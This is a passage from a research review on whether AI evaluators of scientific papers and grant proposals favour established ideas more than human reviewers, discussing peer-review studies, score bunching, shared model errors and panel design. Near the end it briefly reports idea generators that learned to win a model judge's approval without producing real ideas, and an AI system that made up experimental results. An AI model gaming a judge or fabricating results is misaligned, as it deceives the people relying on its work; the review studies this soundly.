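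Boudreau and colleagues consider three explanations for these patterns. Self-interest fits poorly, because the effect of closeness didn't depend on an evaluator's seniority or on how novel the proposal was. They also reject the idea that evaluators were responding to uncertainty, partly because scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for other proposals. They favour a third explanation, that evaluators misread ideas outside the established paradigm because they interpret them through what they already know. However, the evidence against the uncertainty explanation is weak for novelty. If all the evaluators disliked unpredictable projects to a similar degree, they would all mark novel proposals down and the spread would stay the same.

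Novelty can also help a proposal. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human evaluators were more likely to select the ones that people had rated as more novel. This may differ from the result based on counts of keyword pairs because people who like a proposal may call it novel as a compliment, which doesn't affect a count. In Mahoney's experiment, reviewers' ratings of methods had a correlation of 0.94 with their recommendations to publish, so their separate scores may all reflect one overall impression.

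### Scientists rating ideas based on their own papers

The largest recent source on human ratings of hypotheses is Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine with some chemistry and social science, and proceeded in three steps:

1. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the factual background and the authors' own hypothesis. In the example they give, the puzzle is why poor borrowers repay loans more reliably when a whole group is liable. The authors' hypothesis is that members of the group watch and put pressure on one another.
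2. Twenty-six models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. A filter removed puzzles and background that gave the authors' hypothesis away.
3. An author of the paper received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The author rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt it.

Only 6 percent of the 112,101 invited scientists took part (6,749), and 5,259 of these supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings. The participants resembled the other scientists in career length, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, but people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

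Bao and colleagues measured how closely each AI hypothesis resembled the author's own by the cosine similarity of their texts. They then compared the hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, so that generous and harsh raters would not distort the results. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with:

- 0.34 points more for probability
- 0.23 points more for feasibility
- 0.32 points less for novelty
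- 0.13 points more willingness to adopt the idea, beyond what the three other ratings explain

These figures imply that willingness to adopt rose by about 0.23 points in total, so the quality ratings account for less than half of the increase.

The higher probability ratings need not reflect bias. These scientists had already written a paper about the puzzle, and if their data supported their hypothesis, they had good reason to think a similar one was probably true. The extra 0.13 points are harder to justify, since they remain after allowing for how likely, feasible and novel the scientist thought the idea was. But an idea close to a scientist's own may suit her equipment and skills in ways the feasibility rating doesn't capture, and the scientists did not rate how important each idea would be if true.

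The study also found that an extra point for probability raised scientists' willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. By these figures, an idea that seems one point less likely to be true has to seem about two and a half points more novel for scientists to be equally willing to adopt it.

Scientists in Bao and colleagues' study gave novelty a positive weight, meaning that they preferred the more novel of two ideas that seemed equally probable and feasible. Bao and colleagues nonetheless conclude that scientists discount novelty and are averse to risk. But giving probability a lot of weight isn't necessarily risk aversion, because anyone who wants a project to succeed will care about its chances. The result could still be compatible with a penalty for novel grant proposals. Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators gave a single score,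 which may have fallen because very novel ideas seemed less likely to work.

Probability mattered a little more in biology and medicine (0.33 points) than in social science (0.27). Bao and colleagues attribute this to the cost of failed experiments in the life sciences. They also found that highly cited scientists rated the ideas' quality much as other scientists did but were less willing to adopt them, most clearly in social science. This reluctance could reflect their attitude to AI as easily as an attachment to accepted theory.

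AI evaluators that rated the same hypotheses agreed only weakly with the scientists, but scientists don't agree closely with one another either. Bao and colleagues looked at reviews of 26,731 conference papers and found that one reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

### Own view, the field's view, or caution

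Raters' preference for their own views has the best evidence of the three. Mahoney and Koehler both found that it affected ratings of a study's quality when the methods were the same, though the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The Bayesian argument for distrusting surprising results doesn't apply to ratings of the methods alone, and it doesn't justify failing to notice that a reported number of children is impossible.

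None of these studies isolates a preference for the field's view. Mahoney's reviewers presumably agreed with their field, so they may have been favouring their own opinion, and Koehler's parapsychologists followed their own opinion against most scientists. In Bao and colleagues' survey, an author with an unorthodox hypothesis would count as favouring her own view if she liked another unorthodox idea, and the survey did not measure how well either idea fitted accepted theory. Boudreau and colleagues compared proposals with the whole literature, but they measured unusual combinations of keywords, which need not conflict with accepted theory. A proposal to treat diabetes with a gout drug might combine new keywords without contradicting accepted theory, while a proposal arguing that insulin resistance does not cause diabetes would contradict much of it using only familiar keywords.

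To isolate this preference, researchers could ask scientists what they believe about a disputed question and what they think most specialists believe, then have them rate evidence on both sides. Raters whose two answers differed, or who had no opinion of their own, would be the informative ones.

Caution needs a different test, because a cautious rater can favour orthodox ideas even when estimating every probability correctly. Suppose one project has a 60 percent chance of an advance worth 10 units, and another has a 6 percent chance of an advance worth 100. Both are worth 6 units on average. A rater who accepts these figures and still prefers the first project is cautious. If a rater instead gives the second project a 2 percent chance because it is unfamiliar, that is a misjudgement, and it would lead the rater to undervalue the project even without any dislike of risk. Researchers can tell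 the two raters apart by asking for the probability and the value separately.

Caution may also make more sense for an individual researcher than for a funding agency. A young biologist with money for a single project has good reason to prefer the 60 percent chance, since a failure could end her career. An agency that funds hundreds of projects gains little from avoiding the riskier ones, because it can expect its successes and failures to average out. If its reviewers judge proposals as they would judge their own next project, the agency may be more cautious than it needs to be.

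The right human baseline depends on whether an AI evaluator is being compared with one rater or with many. When raters hold different theories, averaging their ratings partly cancels their preferences for their own views. It does not cancel caution or a preference for the field's accepted view, which the raters share. An AI evaluator could therefore favour accepted ideas less than a typical reviewer with a theory to defend, but more than the average of a varied panel.

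## Do AI evaluators favour accepted ideas more than human raters do?

Answering this question requires ratings of the same work by people and models, and a separate measure of how closely the work follows accepted ideas. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, come closest to this. They had language models review papers that human reviewers had scored for computing conferences, and compared both sets of scores with measures of how conventional and how disruptive each paper was. The models' scores rose slightly with conventionality, while the reviewers' scores fell. Both fell with disruption, and one model's scores fell more steeply than the reviewers'. This suggests that models favour accepted ideas somewhat more than human reviewers do, but weaknesses in the study could account for much of the difference.

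### Conventional and disruptive papers

The collection contains about 28,000 papers from 2017 to 2023, mostly on machine learning. Nine open models scored each paper from 1 to 10 based on its full text. A database of publication records supplied the other measures for a subset of the papers.

The measure of conventionality, which Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced in 2013, depends on a paper's references. It takes every pair of journals in the reference list and calculates how much more often researchers cite the two together than chance would predict:

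z = (observed joint citations − joint citations expected by chance) / standard deviation

A pair of computer vision journals would have a high z-score, and a computer vision journal paired with a soil chemistry journal would have a low one. A paper's conventionality is the median z-score of its journal pairs.

The disruption index measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of its sources or together with them:

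D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The index is 1 if all these later papers cite only the paper, meaning it has displaced its sources, and −1 if they all cite both.

The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the review scores.

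| | Human reviewers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Conventionality | −0.13 | about 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Novelty | −0.10 | about 0.04 to 0.10 for most |
| Disruption | −0.09 | negative, down to −0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B |
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B |

The rows for conventionality and novelty seem to contradict each other, since the models appear to favour both and the reviewers neither. The sign of the novelty score probably explains this. In the original measure, novelty is the z-score at the tenth percentile of a paper's journal pairs, so a low score means the paper contains some very unusual pairings. Akella and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the sign. If they used the raw score, the two rows agree, and the models favoured familiar combinations while the reviewers favoured unfamiliar ones.

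All these correlations are small. Even a correlation of 0.15 means that conventionality accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in a model's scores.

### What else could produce the difference

The choice of papers may have distorted the human figures. Akella and colleagues describe the subset in two ways. In one passage, it contains the papers for which the later measures were available. In another, it contains "hit" papers (among the most cited in their field) that reviewers had rated highly, hits that reviewers had missed, and other papers that reviewers had rated highly. The second description leaves out poorly rated papers that few people cited, so every poorly rated paper in the subset is a hit.

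That would make reviewers seem to dislike whatever hits have in common. Suppose that reviewers don't care about conventionality and give high ratings to half of 500 conventional papers and half of 500 unconventional ones. Suppose also that 20 percent of the conventional papers and 10 percent of the unconventional ones become hits, whatever their ratings. The sample would then contain:

- 250 conventional papers with high ratings and 50 with low ratings, so 83 percent have high ratings
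- 250 unconventional papers with high ratings and 25 with low ratings, so 91 percent have high ratings

The reviewers now appear to favour unconventional work. The models' scores were not used to choose the papers, so this would affect the human correlations much more than the models'.

The disruption index has a different problem, because it depends on how often people cite a paper. For example, one paper might have 20 citations and another 400. For each, a quarter of the citing papers ignore its references, and another 1,000 later papers cite its references but not the paper itself. The first paper's index is (5 − 15) / 1,020, or about −0.01, and the second's is (100 − 300) / 1,400, or about −0.14. The more cited paper looks less disruptive, although the same share of its citing papers ignore its references. GPT-OSS-120B's scores followed citations more closely than the reviewers' scores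 did, so they could also fall more steeply as disruption rises, even if the model is not biased against radical work.

The length of a paper's reference list also affects its disruption index. A paper with no recorded references gets an index of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, while a long list gives later papers more chances to cite the same sources, which lowers the index. A model that rewards thorough discussion of earlier work would therefore tend to give lower scores to papers that the index counts as disruptive.

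Chance could also explain part of the difference. Akella and colleagues report no significance tests or sample size for these correlations, but their follow-up experiments on the same subset used 339 papers for GPT-OSS-120B. With that many papers, the difference between two such correlations has a standard error of about 0.08, so the 0.12 gap on disruption could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on conventionality, which is at least 0.18, but the problem with the sample could affect that comparison most.

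The models' training data may also have included these papers or later discussions of them. A model that recognises a famous paper can give it a high score without judging it. This would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B predicted citations better than the reviewers, who scored the papers before anyone had cited them. One of the three authors works for AllSci, an investment-backed company, but the gaps in reporting matter more than this affiliation.

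Finally, neither measure shows whether a paper agrees with accepted theory. A paper can overturn a theory while citing the usual journals, just as a proposal in the grant study by Boudreau and colleagues could challenge one while using the usual keywords. The human result may also not apply outside computing. Machine-learning conferences ask reviewers to reward novelty, whereas the medical evaluators in the grant study seem to have marked down the most novel proposals.

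Another test casts doubt on the idea that models recognise disruptive work and dislike it. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to estimate seven properties of 300 papers in six fields. The models' estimates of disruptiveness, semantic novelty and conceptual innovation barely correlated with the values calculated from publication records, with or without web search and bibliographic tools. If models can't tell which papers are disruptive, a model that scores disruptive papers lower is probably responding to something else, such as the length of the reference list or a fashionable topic.

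The models' overall marks on SciTaste-Bench are less informative. Citations and journal prestige make up about 45 percent of the overall "innovation score" that models have to match, the size and international spread of the team another 10 percent, and disruptiveness only 9 percent. One physics paper on cooling trapped atoms has a disruptiveness of 79 out of 100 but an overall score of 46. A judge that matched these scores perfectly would strongly favour work that its field already celebrates, so a low mark is not a sign of conformity. (Most of the team works at Alibaba, which makes three of the ten models.)

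### Scores bunched near the top

Model reviewers tend to score papers higher than human reviewers do, and they use only part of the scale. In the study by Akella and colleagues, the models' average scores for full papers ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, while typical human scores were between 3 and 7. The models' scores were off by about 0.6 to 1.0 points on papers that people had rated 7 or higher, but by 4.5 to 6.2 points on those rated 3 or lower. Telling GPT-OSS-120B that only 5 percent of papers deserve an 8 or more, and having it reason for longer, reduced its average error from 1.9 to 1.1 points.

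Bao and colleagues found the same bunching when three models rated some of the hypotheses that scientists had rated in their survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the literature before answering, mostly gave ratings a little above the middle of the nine-point scale. Explicitly encouraging extreme ratings increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

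When a model's scores are bunched together, its preference for accepted ideas can look smaller than it is. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. People mark unorthodox proposals down by 0.5 points and the model marks them down by 0.25, so the model looks half as biased. But the model's penalty is half a standard deviation, compared with a quarter for people. If a funder supports the top tenth of proposals and few of them are unorthodox, an unorthodox proposal of average merit has about a 6 percent chance of success with the human raters and less than 4 percent with the model.

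Bunched scores can also make a judge look conservative when it isn't. For example, suppose a judge gives every hypothesis a 7, while human experts give two of ten radical hypotheses a 9 and the other eight a 4. Only the two rated 9 turn out to be true. The judge scored those two 2 points lower than the experts did, so someone who examines only the successes will conclude that it undervalues radical ideas. But it scored the eight failures 3 points higher than the experts did, and only a comparison that includes them will reveal that the judge isn't biased against radical ideas.

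Newer models show a milder version of the problem. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. All three models finished training before submissions opened, which reduces the risk that the papers were in their training data. The researchers chose equal numbers of rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers accepted for talks, which are reserved for the best work, and matched the three groups by topic.

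All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. The published test statistics fit a sample of 150 papers rather than the 300 the study describes. If the sample was 150, an accepted paper outscored a rejected one about 79 percent of the time with GPT-5.4, 75 percent with Claude, 69 percent with Gemini and 92 percent with human reviewers, counting ties as half. The comparison favours the human reviewers because the conference used their scores to decide which papers to accept.

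None of the models distinguished posters from talks. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave both groups a median score of 6, and Gemini gave both a median of 8. On the papers chosen for talks, GPT-5.4 and Claude were harsher than people, while Gemini was more generous. A narrow range of scores is enough to explain this pattern without any preference for accepted ideas. Nobody measured whether the papers chosen for talks were bolder, so the harsher scores don't show that GPT-5.4 and Claude undervalue bold work.

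### Disagreeing with experts

Model judges often disagree with human experts about which ideas are good, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the experts. This disagreement doesn't show that the models favour accepted ideas more than the experts do, since a judge that favoured unusual ideas, or whose ratings were mostly noise, would also disagree with them.

In Bao and colleagues' comparison, no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The researchers also took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently and checked whether the Deep Research judge preferred the same one. It did so on 55 percent of pairs for probability, 43 percent for novelty and 41 percent for feasibility. The judge often gave both hypotheses almost the same rating. If ties counted as errors, that would explain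 why two of the figures fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scientists' preference for their own ideas, which a judge can't account for without knowing what those ideas are. Agreement improved in most settings when the researchers told a judge to adopt a persona based on the scientist's own hypotheses. The persona didn't significantly help the Deep Research judge, and it made that judge's novelty ratings less accurate when it conflicted with the retrieved literature about what was new.

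Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found weak agreement between models and human raters in another field, AI safety. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, which ten researchers scored, discussed in pairs and scored again. Models then had to choose the proposal that a researcher preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time and most of the others were close to chance, compared with an estimated 77 percent for the researchers themselves.

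Before discussion, the researchers agreed with colleagues' preferences only 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so the human figure of 77 percent describes cases that the researchers found relatively clear. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points.

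Baig and colleagues identified two main causes of the models' errors, and neither was a preference for established ideas. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69 percent of the time, much closer to the researchers' accuracy.

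A model that disagrees with experts doesn't necessarily have worse judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement by results. A model received a fixed problem in AI research, designed experiments one after another for a separate coding agent to run, and drew conclusions from the outcomes. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result and the low scores on *TASTE* can both be right, because choosing the next experiment on a given problem is a different skill from choosing which problem deserves attention.

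### Familiar writing and surprising ideas

A model could favour accepted ideas without comparing them with any theory, by preferring text that resembles what it has read or would write. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for such a preference in *LLM-REVal*. They took 100 real conference papers and had an AI system write 100 more on the same topics. The system made up its results instead of running experiments. A reviewing system based on DeepSeek-R1 then scored all the papers.

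The reviewing system gave the AI-written papers an average score of 6.21, compared with 5.94 for the human-written ones. Within matched pairs, the AI-written paper scored higher 66 percent of the time and the human-written paper 26 percent. Other reviewing models also favoured the AI-written papers. When people judged the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the AI-written paper, they preferred the human-written paper in 57 percent of cases and the AI-written one in 33 percent. The reviewing system was most likely to be wrong on these pairs, so they don't show how people would have judged all 100.

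Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the writing alone by having a model polish the wording of human papers, paragraph by paragraph, while preserving the content. After it had polished 40 percent of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. The ideas stayed the same, so this is evidence of a preference for a style. That preference could still put unorthodox ideas at a disadvantage if they have to be explained in unfamiliar terms or unusual ways.

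The reviewing system also seemed to penalise negative wording. Human-written papers scored lower the more words they contained about bias, risk, attacks or limitations. Scores for AI-written papers rose with the number of such words, but the overall tone of those papers stayed positive, so framing may matter more than subject. Li and colleagues say that human reviewers valued the critical papers that the system kept rejecting after repeated revisions. However, real reviewers had given those papers only about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted just one.

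A bias against criticism would matter here because many challenges to accepted theory are negative claims, for example that a supposed cause has no effect. In Bao and colleagues' study, all 26 language models proposed hypotheses of no effect or no difference less often than scientists did. The scientists' ratings could help show whether model judges also rate these hypotheses too low.

A possible mechanism involves perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words, or pieces of words:

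perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. Training lowers a model's perplexity on text that resembles its training data. An abstract should therefore have lower perplexity when it states a familiar idea in familiar terms than when it joins ideas people rarely connect.

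Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated the perplexity of more than two million papers with five open models. They used papers published soon after each model's training ended, so the models could not have memorised them. To check that perplexity reflected more than word choice, they replaced words with synonyms. This changed a typical abstract's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. Papers that experts had called surprising had higher perplexity than those called unsurprising, and papers on lists of the year's breakthroughs also had high perplexity.

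The most surprising papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. They got fewer citations in the short term but often appeared in prestigious journals. In the humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work was the most celebrated. A judge that consistently marked down surprising papers in the sciences would therefore reject many bad ones, but also an unusually large share of the best.

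Zhang and Evans did not ask the models to rate any papers, so their study doesn't show that model judges do this. A text that is hard for a model to predict could still get a good rating from it, and companies train models further before offering them as assistants. The polishing experiment is consistent with the mechanism, since rewriting by a model presumably makes a text easier for models to predict, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. A direct test would correlate a judge's ratings with the perplexity of the papers it rates.

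Across about 8,000 conference papers, Zhang and Evans found that human reviewers gave slightly higher ratings to papers with higher perplexity under language models. The correlation was almost negligible, as low as 0.03 for some models, but Akella and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to conventional papers. If model judges gave high-perplexity papers clearly lower ratings, they would be introducing a preference that these reviewers did not have.

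Bao and colleagues found that a version of perplexity did little better than chance at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist considered more novel. All of the hypotheses came from language models and addressed the same puzzle, so they probably differed much less in perplexity than papers from across science do. Perplexity may therefore be useless for ranking a shortlist of similar proposals, even if it can separate surprising papers from ordinary ones.

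### Ideas whose fate is known

Zhang and Evans mention two ideas that met scepticism before scientists accepted them, continental drift and the role of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach ulcers. Asking a current model to rate either idea would reveal little, because its training text covers their later acceptance, and telling it to pretend that the year is 1982 doesn't remove that knowledge.

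One way round this is to train a model only on text from before the idea was accepted. Less of that text is available, so it would be difficult to make the model good enough to judge a scientific argument. Any later commentary left in the training data, such as a modern introduction to an old paper, could also reveal that the idea was later accepted.

The alternative is to have current models rate new work, then wait to see whether the ideas turn out to be right. Zhang and Evans did this with perplexity instead of ratings. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used ratings, but compared them with the conference's decisions, which were made within months. Those decisions show what reviewers thought at the time, not whether the ideas were right.

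In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models propose ideas rather than how well they rate them. They gave six models a snapshot of the research literature ending in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This scoring rewards a model for predicting what most researchers will do next, so a high score could be a sign of conformity. Even a brilliant proposal would count as a failure if nobody else pursued it in 2026.

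A fair historical test would also need unorthodox ideas that failed, because a judge that gives the bacterial theory of ulcers a low rating may still be right to give most theories like it low ratings. It would need human ratings from the same period too, such as referee reports or grant scores. Without them, the test could show that a model was too conservative, but not that it was more conservative than the scientists of the time.

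Mahoney's 1977 study of human reviewers varied how well a hypothesis fit accepted theory while keeping its evidence fixed. None of the studies of model judges described here does this. His method would be much easier to use on models, because a model can judge every version of a paper in separate conversations, with no memory of the others, whereas each of his reviewers could read only one. Researchers could also repeat this with hundreds of papers. They would need new papers on current disputes, because a model may recognise Mahoney's paper about children and puzzles and identify the purpose of his experiment.

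## How do human and AI biases combine, and how can they be measured and reduced?

Model judges often work alongside human reviewers. In 2026, the AI conference AAAI provided model-written reviews in addition to human ones (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*). How unconventional ideas fare then depends on how biased each kind of review is and how the institution combines them.

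### Filters, averages and second opinions

In an invented example, human reviewers pass 80 percent of a funder's good conventional proposals and 60 percent of its good unconventional ones. A model passes 80 and 50 percent, respectively. If the model screens the proposals first and its errors are independent of the reviewers', 64 percent of the good conventional proposals pass both stages (0.80 × 0.80), but only 30 percent of the good unconventional ones do (0.50 × 0.60).

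With human reviewers alone, a good unconventional idea is 0.75 times as likely to be accepted as a good conventional one. Adding the model as a filter lowers that ratio to 0.47. The model's extra bias explains only part of the drop, because the ratios for the two stages multiply. A filter as biased as the reviewers would still lower the ratio to 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75).

The table compares this filter with other arrangements. Its last two columns cover the case where the model and the reviewers reject as many of the same ideas as their pass rates allow.

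| Arrangement | Conventional / unconventional passed, independent errors (%) | Ratio | Conventional / unconventional passed, same errors (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80 / 60 | 0.75 | 80 / 60 | 0.75 |
| Model alone | 80 / 50 | 0.63 | 80 / 50 | 0.63 |
| Both must pass the idea | 64 / 30 | 0.47 | 80 / 50 | 0.63 |
| Average of their scores | 88 / 57 | 0.65 | 80 / 55 | 0.69 |
| Either may pass the idea | 96 / 80 | 0.83 | 80 / 60 | 0.75 |

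If a person and a model reject the same unconventional ideas, 50 percent survive a filter that requires both to approve, which is more than would survive if their errors were independent. Shared errors are a drawback when approval from either judge is enough, because the second opinion then adds nothing. Accepting an idea when either judge approves is best for unconventional ideas, but people have to read everything the model rejects, and more bad ideas get through.

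The row for averaging assumes bell-shaped scores with the same spread for people and the model. Averaging cancels some of the random error that makes judges reject good ideas, so the pass rate for conventional ideas rises from 80 to 88 percent. It doesn't cancel the penalty that both judges apply to unconventional ideas, which pass slightly less often than with people alone. If the model's scores are bunched together, as they often are, a plain average gives them little weight.

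A small scoring penalty can greatly affect decisions near a cut-off. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, human-written papers scored only 0.28 points lower on average than AI-written ones, but the reviewing system accepted 49 percent of them, compared with 78 percent of the AI-written papers.

In practice, human and AI errors may be closer to independent than to identical. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human reviewers' scores, compared with 0.49 between AI reviewers. This suggests that a model used as a first filter would reject many ideas that people would have passed. But the correlation covers papers of every kind, and the overlap could be different for good unconventional work.

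*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that grant reviewers agree weakly with one another and that the best model agreed with them even less. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), models predicted experts' scores almost as well from a title and summary as from a whole proposal, so they were probably guessing from patterns. The paper suggests using models to break ties or to flag proposals that may have drawn unusually harsh reviewers. Flagging is safer for unconventional ideas because it gives a rejected proposal another chance, whereas tie-breaking would let the model's preferences decide the outcome when reviewers are tied.

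### When many institutions use one model

Suppose five funders consider the same good unconventional idea. If each uses its own reviewers, who wrongly reject it 40 percent of the time and err independently, all five reject it about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). If all five use the model from the example, and it always gives the same text the same verdict, all five reject it 50 percent of the time. Five different models with the same bias but independent errors would all reject it only about 3 percent of the time. Most of the harm therefore comes from sharing one model rather than from the model's extra bias.

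The closest field evidence comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got a rejection recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. They estimate that an applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

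Part of the excess may reflect real differences between applicants, since a weak candidate would do badly with independent employers too. The vendor also built many different models, and a simulation found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least one of them. Funders that all used the same model and prompt would offer less variety.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show mathematically that, under certain conditions, sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of everyone's decisions, even if the algorithm never fails unexpectedly. Decision-makers with highly correlated evaluations overlook the same "hidden gems".

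### How much a panel of models adds

A panel of models would avoid this problem if its members made different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far they do, using a standard formula:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had errors with an average correlation of 0.21, so they gave as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three gave only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models did not help much, because frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors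 as Google's models shared with one another.

Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models made the judges' errors more independent, raising the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, independent judges improve a panel only if they are also accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier models from different companies.

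*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for nine models from seven developers, which judged what one sentence implies about another. Together, the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, while human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The study treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may reflect a different reading of the sentences.

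Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes on one test. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

These tests used everyday questions, pairs of answers and pairs of sentences, so they don't show whether models share more errors on unconventional scientific claims. If every model applies the same penalty to such claims, averaging over more models won't remove it.

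### What evaluators and generators learn from ratings

Developers can also train an evaluator on human ratings. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. On new pairs in biology, the model picked the hypothesis the scientist preferred 69 percent of the time for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for probability. Bao and colleagues compare these figures with the 61 percent agreement between conference reviewers, a loose benchmark because those reviewers judged whole papers, many of them in other fields.

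The advantage over an untrained judge is also smaller when the untrained judge compares two hypotheses directly instead of rating each one separately. The untrained Deep Research judge did badly with separate ratings, but in direct comparisons it was right 61 percent of the time for novelty, 59 percent for feasibility and 61 percent for probability. A single model trained on all fields scored 62 to 63 percent for novelty. However, the judges' choices in direct comparisons changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning.

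Training a model on scientists' ratings teaches it their preferences along with their expertise. A preference that most of the scientists share will remain in the model, just as it remains when a panel averages its ratings. Testing the model's accuracy on new ratings can't reveal this preference, because those ratings reflect it too.

The source of the ratings determines which preferences a model learns. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a judge on citations, which reflect the preferences of a whole field. Surprising papers tend to attract fewer citations in the short term, so a judge trained on early citations might learn to undervalue them. *TIGER* (2026) instead trains a separate evaluator on each researcher's own ratings, which deliberately preserves that person's taste. This could help someone looking for a project, but a funder who used it would be relying on one person's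 opinion.

Both projects then use the evaluator to train a model that proposes ideas, so the generator is rewarded for matching any preference the evaluator has. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes generators that learned to get a model judge's approval without producing a real idea, even though the researchers tried more than fifty ways of instructing the judge. A person reading the output can spot that kind of cheating, but it would be harder to notice that a generator had learned to stay close to accepted theory, because each of its ideas would look reasonable.

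Liu and colleagues use game theory to show how such adaptation could sustain itself. In their model, authors choose between exploratory papers and papers designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between reading carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. Careful reviewers accept 65 percent of exploratory papers and 45 percent of the others, while superficial reviewers do the reverse. Because papers designed to get accepted take less effort to produce, authors start to prefer them once superficial reviews exceed a quarter of the total. These papers also add to reviewers' workload, which makes superficial reviewing more attractive.

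If both groups switch completely, the conference still accepts 65 percent of its papers, but the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. These numbers are illustrative, and the loss follows from assuming that papers that take less work to produce are worth 0.6 times as much as exploratory ones. A steady acceptance rate could therefore hide a loss of value, but the model doesn't show that this is happening. With the same numbers, careful audits of more than 75 percent of submissions would reverse the change.

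Rewarding a generator for real results avoids the judge's preferences, but the generator may still favor safe ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that proposed improvements to AI training methods and was rewarded for how well each one worked when a program ran it. The average reward rose during training, but the best result did not. In similar experiments, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) added a penalty for repeating earlier ideas, which seems to have kept the proposals from becoming more alike.

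### A test for people and models

To find out whether a model adds to the human preference for accepted ideas, researchers need to vary the soundness of the evidence separately from its fit with accepted theory. Koehler's telepathy experiment did roughly this with people. A version for both people and models could work as follows:

1. Choose current disputes in several fields and write new manuscripts about them, so that no model has seen the papers or knows which side won.
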